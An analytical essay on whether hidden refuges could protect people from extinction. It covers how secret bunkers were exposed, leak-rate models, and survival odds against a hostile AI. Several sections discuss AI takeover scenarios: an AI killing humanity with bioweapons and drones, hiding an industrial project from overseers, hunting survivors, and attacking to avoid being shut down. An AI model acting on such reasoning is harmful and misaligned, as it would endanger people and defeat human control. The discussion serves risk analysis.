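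Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, yet the wider public didn't learn what they had done until 1974, when the government allowed a former officer to publish a book about it. But the Soviet Union knew during the war, because one of the code-breakers, John Cairncross, was passing it secrets. Nobody outside Russian intelligence can rule out that the Soviet Union also knew about the Greenbrier.

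### What gives a site away

| Site | Time before the public learned of it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | 34 years | an insider's tip |
| Mount Weather | 16 years | a plane crash |
| RSG-6, Warren Row | probably a few years | activists who got inside |
| Burlington | over 20 years | a journalist's investigation |
| Konjic | about 40 years | the collapse of the state |
| Gibraltar chamber | about 55 years | cavers following a rumour |
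| Natanz | about two years | an exile group |
| Fordow | about three years | foreign intelligence |
| Complex near Beijing | probably less than a year | satellite images |

Only the Greenbrier was clearly exposed by an insider who talked to a journalist. Exile groups and intelligence agencies may also rely on insiders, but they seldom reveal their sources.

Secret facilities are probably at most risk of discovery during construction. The 150-person refuge described earlier has 15,000 cubic metres of air. Digging it out would produce about 22,500 cubic metres of rubble, because rock takes up about half as much space again once broken. That is 2,250 truckloads of ten cubic metres each, and in a heap three metres high it would cover slightly more than a football pitch. Commercial satellites now photograph most of the Earth's land almost every day, with pixels three or four metres across, so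 the heap would fill several hundred pixels.

The builders of a refuge could avoid much of this by using an old mine, as Jebari suggests, or by digging under another project, as at the Greenbrier. But they would still have to buy equipment, and a supplier can learn a lot from an order. Someone who saw the order for 110 urinals could have guessed that the Greenbrier was expecting many men. Bulk orders for air filters and decades' worth of food would be at least as revealing.

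Staff are harder to hide after construction ends, because they need to explain where they work. The Greenbrier's permanent employees posed as audiovisual contractors and spent 15–20% of their time repairing televisions and doing similar jobs. A refuge's operators could similarly present it as, say, a research station for long space missions. Outsiders would know that people lived there, but not how much food it had or what its real purpose was.

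### The sites nobody can count

These cases can't tell us how often secret facilities fail to stay secret, because nobody can count the ones that are still hidden.

Suppose ten secret sites are each known to 500 people. One leaks after ten years, and the other nine stay hidden for 30. That is one leak in 140,000 person-years across all ten sites, but a historian who knew only about the exposed site would count one leak in 5,000 person-years and overestimate the leak rate by a factor of 28.

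Late discoveries such as Burlington and the Gibraltar chamber add some long-lasting secrets to the record. But the record still omits sites that nobody has declassified or found, and other governments may have destroyed their files or kept their sites in use.

Any recent site in the table must have been secret for only a short time, because a site begun in 2006 has not had time to stay hidden for 34 years. These short times are therefore not evidence that secrets now last only a few years. Satellites have certainly made large excavations harder to hide, but the table can't show by how much.

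### How fast do secrets leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that huge scientific conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon fall apart. Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* per year of revealing it, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

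*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

His lowest estimate of *p* is 4.09 in a million. If 10,000 people know the secret, *φ* is about 0.040. Over 30 years, *φt* is 1.20, and the chance of exposure is 70%. If only 500 people know, *φ* is about 0.002 and the chance falls to 6%. His highest estimate of *p* is 60 times larger and gives a very different picture:

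| People who know | Chance of exposure in 30 years, lowest *p* | Chance of exposure in 30 years, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 66% |
| 500 | 6% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 70% | almost 100% |

The model's reliability depends on its estimates of *p*, which come from three American scandals. Grimes assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after about six years. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 National Security Agency employees knew about it. If only 1,000 knew, *p* would be 30 times higher.

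His highest estimate comes from the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, which he says some 500 people kept secret for six years. The third case is the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. It is a poor example of a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

Grimes admits that using only exposed secrets may make *p* too high, the same problem as with the ten imaginary sites. He thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for this, but nobody has measured either effect. At Bletchley Park, 10,000 people kept their secret from 1945 to 1974. The lowest estimate of *p* gives them about a 31% chance of doing so, and the highest gives them practically none. The highest estimate can't apply to every group, then, although many Bletchley staff knew only a small part of the secret.

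The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, as Grimes acknowledges. It would not have helped the British government anticipate the Spies for Peace, or Mount Weather's managers anticipate the plane crash. It also assumes that people are equally likely to talk in any year, but the Greenbrier's secret came out within months of the Soviet Union's collapse, when insiders had less reason to protect it. People guarding a refuge might similarly lose motivation if the catastrophe it was built for never seems to come.

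A leak doesn't always lead to exposure. Children talked about the Greenbrier bunker at school in the 1950s and 1960s, but no newspaper reported it at the time.

Another objection is that an organisation can divide up a secret so that few people know all of it. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, replies that this would fail in science because independent researchers check one another's work. That reply doesn't apply to a bunker, because nobody needs to replicate its construction, and an electrician can wire a room without knowing who will use it.

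#### When the number of insiders grows

Five weeks after the original paper, Grimes (2016) published a *Correction* that fixed an error that matters for refuges. His equation had applied the current yearly leak rate to the whole period, as if the group had always been its present size. For a group that was dying off, the calculated total chance of exposure could fall over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The corrected equation adds up the risk as the group changes size, and gives the same results as before for groups of constant size.

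Jebari's rotation would add 150 insiders every year. With the lowest estimate of *p*, the uncorrected equation gives a 43% chance of exposure within 30 years, and the corrected one gives 25%. Even 25% is far above the 2% for a refuge whose 150 residents never change. With the highest estimate, exposure would be almost certain.

Bringing residents in and out of Jebari's refuge in windowless vehicles and keeping their phones outside could reduce the risk that former residents reveal its location. They could still disclose that the refuge existed and what was in it, but most could not lead anyone to it.

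## Could a refuge survive an adversary that searches for it?

A refuge probably could not survive for long if its adversary was far more capable than people and kept looking. It would have a better chance against an adversary that was weak, short-lived or uninterested in a few people sealed inside a bunker. But many people outside the refuge might survive such an adversary too.

In extinction scenarios, the adversary is almost always an AI, because a human army that hunted down every other survivor would still be alive itself. Human searchers could end humanity only if they meant to die as well, and such a group would probably be too small to search the whole planet. A bunker against human enemies, such as the one Ilya Sutskever had in mind for OpenAI's scientists, therefore serves a different purpose from a refuge against extinction.

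### The case against hiding

Beckstead gives only two sentences to his claim that runaway AI could easily destroy any survivors, but it seems reasonable. A refuge stays in one place, and the hundreds of people who help build and supply it leave behind plans, invoices and permits. An AI that had taken over the world's computers could read all of those records. It could also search for the heat that the occupants and their machines give off. The occupants would have to open the door when their food ran out, but the AI would have no such deadline and could search again every year with better equipment.

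In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an AI called Consensus-1 runs a vast economy of robots by 2030 and finds that people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. A few people survive in bunkers and submarines until drones kill them. The scenario gives these survivors only half a sentence because Kokotajlo and colleagues did not think they would be difficult to find.

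The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes the same point more generally. He argues that an AI able to kill almost everyone could probably find a way to kill the rest. He adds that the right policies towards AI are the same whether it might kill 99% of people or all of them. That may be true of regulation, but the difference matters for refuges, because their whole purpose is to keep some people alive when almost everyone else dies.

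An AI might not need to hunt people to wipe them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could kill everyone without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In that case, even if a refuge stayed hidden for decades, its occupants would have nowhere to go when they left.

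Others think killing everyone would be much harder than this. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called it "incredibly difficult" and said this was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, reached a mixed conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tried to disprove their hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out.

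RAND researchers concluded that even using all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but that a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that cut themselves off. According to The Sociable, RAND judged in its full report, from May 2025, that AI was then unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

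### How hard is it to find people who are hiding?

Nobody has studied a search for a sealed refuge, but people have often hidden from armed enemies. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, roughly 25,000 to 30,000 Jews went into hiding. The occupiers and their helpers found a third of them or more, mostly within two or three years, a rate of very roughly 15% to 20% a year. These people lived among neighbours, and informers could earn a reward for betraying them.

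Remote places have worked better. The Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda hid on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, almost 29 years after the Second World War ended, although searchers and police shot dead two of his three companions. But distance alone does not prevent a search. Turchin and Green report that the Germans used remote islands as secret bases during the war, and that the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, to look for Germans.

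An AI with millions of robots could search far more thoroughly than a navy with other duties, but it would be less likely to learn the location from a leak. In Grimes's model, the risk of a leak depends on the number of people who might talk, and almost all of them would be dead after a catastrophe. Written records would remain, so the greatest danger would come at the start, when the AI either learned the location from those records or had to search the ground.

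### Would ten refuges be safer than one?

Suppose that there are *n* refuges, and that each year the adversary has a probability *f* of finding any particular one. If it finds them independently, the chance that it has found them all after *t* years is

(1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*)^*n*

With ten refuges, this gives:

| Chance of finding each refuge per year | All ten found within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
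|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 45% | 94% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If an adversary has a 5% chance of finding each refuge in any given year, it would probably find six or seven out of ten within 20 years, but there is a 99% chance that at least one would remain. If the yearly chance is 20%, the same assurance would require about 400 refuges.

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that a single leak reveals all ten. At the 5% discovery rate, the chance of losing every refuge within 20 years rises from about 1% to 31%:

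0.30 + 0.70 × 0.012 = 0.31

Building ten more refuges would hardly help, because the chance would still be 30%. Halving the risk of the leak would cut the chance to 16%. Extra refuges help only to the extent that finding one does not lead the adversary to the rest.

A single government programme would do badly by this standard, because one office would hold the plans, the budget and the list of suppliers for every site. Ten groups in different countries that did not know about one another would do much better, but they would lose most of the benefits of cooperation. Groups of 150 people, for example, could not plan to meet afterwards to share skills or reduce inbreeding. It would also be hard to raise public money for the groups, because nobody could check that all ten existed.

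Islands, submarines and isolated peoples already have some of this independence, because no single archive describes how to find them all. Turchin and Green recommend a mix of refuges for a similar reason. They point out that a bunker in a known location is much easier to target than a submarine, which can move and is built to hide.

The model also assumes that the search stays equally effective over time. It might become less effective if the adversary finds the easy sites first or loses interest. But a growing robot economy could improve it very quickly. In *AI 2027*, that economy would double about once a year even without trading with people. Suppose that each of the ten refuges has only a 0.1% chance of discovery in the first year, and that the search effort then doubles annually. The chance that the adversary has found them all is still about 1% after ten years but 85% after 12, so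 staying hidden for a decade would not guarantee even two more years.

### What depth bought at Fordow

An adversary that finds a refuge may still be unable to destroy it. The best recent evidence on deeply buried sites comes from Fordow, Iran's once-secret enrichment plant. Outside estimates usually put its main halls 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain.

On 22 June 2025, American aircraft dropped 12 of the world's largest conventional penetrating bombs on Fordow. Each weighed more than 13 tonnes and, by the usual estimate, could go through about 60 metres of earth before exploding. Israel had been bombing Iran for over a week, but it had no comparable bomb and no aircraft that could carry one.

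President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites, but a preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, suggested that it had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The Pentagon soon put the delay at up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected very significant damage at Fordow because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. Months later, his inspectors had still not been able to enter the site to check.

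Fordow's depth protected it from almost every air force in the world, but not from the strongest one. It also left the attacker unsure how much damage the strike had done. Similar uncertainty might save a refuge if the adversary assumed that everyone inside was dead and moved on, but a patient adversary would come back.

Centrifuges are an imperfect guide to how people would fare, because people can survive shaking that would wreck a centrifuge. Cheyenne Mountain's buildings stand on springs to reduce the shaking. But a refuge's occupants also depend on pumps, air cleaners and a power plant, and an attacker could kill them by damaging this equipment without reaching them. Independence from the surface therefore matters more than it does in a catastrophe that doesn't target refuges, because an adversary could cut off anything the refuge took from outside.

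Digging deeper would help only up to a point, because a deeper refuge is harder to cool. An AI that controlled mines and factories could also dig. An adversary with decades to spare could reach any depth at which people could live.

### Who can wait longer?

A refuge that nobody finds must still last longer than the threat. If the adversary has a constant chance *d* each year of breaking down, losing a war or giving up, the chance that it does so within the *T* years that the refuge can stay closed is

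1 − (1 − *d*)^*T*

| Chance per year that the threat ends | Refuge with 1 year of supplies | 5 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |

The 30-year column is for a refuge like Jebari's, which nobody has built. Private sellers promise five years at most, and a five-year refuge is useful mainly against a threat that will probably end soon.

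An AI that had defeated humanity might have almost no chance of disappearing. According to a comment on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the AI would not need to hurry once people had lost control, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Those plans might change, but the occupants of a refuge could not count on that happening before their food ran out.

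Even if the AI stopped searching, the survivors could not safely start farming. The 150 people in the earlier farming example would need about 47 hectares of wheat, roughly 65 football pitches, and could not hide it from anything watching from above. They would have to keep living on stored food until the adversary was gone or tolerated them.

The adversary could also defeat a refuge without finding it, by leaving the occupants no habitable world to return to. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable by organising the large-scale production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. The AI would have to conceal an enormous industrial project from everyone who might stop it.

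### If the first attack is blind

An adversary can choose a weapon that cannot search for a refuge, such as an engineered pathogen. A sealed refuge would keep out a pathogen released on purpose just as it would keep out a natural disease. Even in *AI 2027*, the bunkers work against the biological attack, but the people in them die because the AI is still there afterwards.

Refuges would therefore be most useful against an attacker who can strike only once. For example, a small group that wants to kill everyone might use an AI model to help it design a pathogen, then die of the disease along with its victims. Nobody would be left to search for survivors, and the occupants of a refuge could come out once the pathogen had disappeared, as they could after any other pandemic.

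An AI might also be unable to follow up its first attack. Vermeer's team listed four things it would need to do to exterminate humanity: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people. The fourth matters because the AI would still have to kill the survivors after society had begun to collapse. If it depended on human staff for electricity and spare parts, killing them would cut off its own supply, and a refuge with a year or two of food might outlast it.

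This reply assumes that the AI attacks before robots can run the power stations, but a careful AI would wait until they could. Consensus-1 does this, and waits unusually long to be sure of winning. Refuges would therefore protect people much better from reckless AIs than from patient ones.

### If the adversary runs down

Turchin and Green describe a more limited danger, in which a computer virus with some AI capabilities takes over armed drones, self-driving cars and household robots and makes them attack people. The machines could not keep factories running, so they would stop attacking when they ran out of fuel, batteries and ammunition. People who had avoided them could then come out safely.

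Turchin and Green argue that a submarine in deep water could survive such an adversary, and so could people on an island without robots. A bunker with a strong door and a few years of food probably could too. Simple equipment would help, because a computer virus can't take over a hand-cranked fan like those in Swiss shelters.

But this kind of attack would probably leave survivors in many places. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* makes the same distinction, saying that survivors are much more likely after an accident with a narrow AI, one that can do only certain tasks, than after an attack by a generally more intelligent one. A refuge would probably not determine whether the species survived such an accident.

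A refuge would prevent extinction only if the adversary could kill everyone on islands, in mountains and at sea, but could not find or break into the refuge. This could happen if the adversary broke down after a single overwhelming attack, but it is hard to think of many other cases.

### Would an AI care about a few hundred people?

A very capable AI might leave a refuge alone. In their paper on islands, Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might not seek out small groups in remote places if they posed no immediate risk, because finding them would take too many resources. They add that the AI's calculation might change over time. They were less hopeful in their earlier paper on submarines, where they wrote that a malicious superintelligence would always be too destructive for refuges to help.

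Another contributor to the same forum discussion expects an AI to weigh the resources it spends on killing people against the results. That might leave a few survivors, with "stone age" technology at best, but the contributor doubts they would be in bunkers.

How much an AI could spend on searching depends on the size of the economy it controls. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. An AI that controlled that much could spend one ten-thousandth of it, or over $10 billion a year, on searching. Two years of searching would then cost as much as the $20 billion that Jebari might pay to build a refuge. As the robot economy grew, the same search would take up a smaller share of it.

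The AI would also have a reason to search for a refuge. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, points out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone might not. Killing people would probably be easier than protecting everything the AI owned from whatever they built next.

This argument is convincing for a surviving country with chip factories, but much less so for 150 people in a mine. If Hanson is right about how slowly such a small group would recover, the AI could leave them alone for centuries before they became dangerous. Whether it would leave them alone depends on how it weighs a small effort now against a small risk much later, which we can't know in advance.

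Even if the AI ignored the survivors, they would still need it to leave them somewhere to live. In *AI 2027*, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. If it left the survivors some land, they could farm there as long as they stayed few and harmless. But if their village could never grow, humanity would avoid extinction and still lose most of the future that Parfit and Sagan hoped to save.

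### Could refuges put an AI off attacking?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences do not have to be perfect. He thinks an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if the attack was likely to fail even partly.

A simple calculation shows why its position matters. Count complete success as worth 1 to the AI and a failed attack as worth 0, and let *v* be the value of carrying on peacefully. If the attack would succeed with probability *p*, the AI gains by attacking only if

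*p* > *v*

An AI that already gets 95% of what it wants would need to be more than 95% sure of success to attack. An AI that expected people to shut it down next week would have a *v* close to zero and might attack even with poor odds.

Most of the defences Buterin has in mind would protect everyone. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, which typically spreads from one person to 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Buterin says these measures would not stop mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones.

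His argument also depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not already control local police and defence forces everywhere, must be unable to hack all of their systems at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead of the others.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the essay, a critic compares defending against a hostile AI to preventing murder. Societies mostly deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone enough body armour to be safe. The critic would focus on making sure that the most powerful AI at any time has good aims.

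Refuges would add little to Buterin's kind of deterrence. They would deter an AI only if it cared that some people survived, and 150 people in a sealed cavern could not punish it. Keeping a weapon or the means to build a rival AI would make them a greater threat, but they would then no longer be too harmless to be worth finding, and the AI would have more reason to hunt them down.

Delaying discovery is a more modest aim. If the adversary has a 20% chance each year of finding any given refuge, a single refuge lasts five years on average, the last of ten between 13 and 14, and the last of a hundred about 24. The delay would matter if somebody else could use it, such as governments still fighting or a second AI that sided with people. If the refuges held the only people left, they would only postpone extinction.

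### What would a very small chance be worth?

A refuge might be worth building even against an adversary that would almost certainly destroy it, because some people think that adversary, AI, is by far the most likely cause of extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%.

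With the lower figure, Jebari's $20 billion refuge would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points if it had a 1% chance of surviving such an attack and restarting humanity. That is $200 million for each 0.001 points, compared with $4 billion in the starting example for blind catastrophes. On these numbers, hostile AI would be the best reason to build a refuge.

The result depends entirely on the refuge's 1% chance, which is an invented number. Turchin and Green guess that submarine refuges would have a 1% to 10% chance of ensuring human survival in an unspecified catastrophe, but they consider such refuges hopeless against a malicious superintelligence. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, the price would rise to $200 billion per 0.001 points. We could not find out by experiment which number is closer, because the answer depends on the abilities and aims of an AI that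 does not yet exist.

Even at the more favourable figure, preventing the attack would be a safer use of the money. Spending the $20 billion on making AI safer would achieve as much as the refuge if it lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9%, and it would also protect everyone outside.
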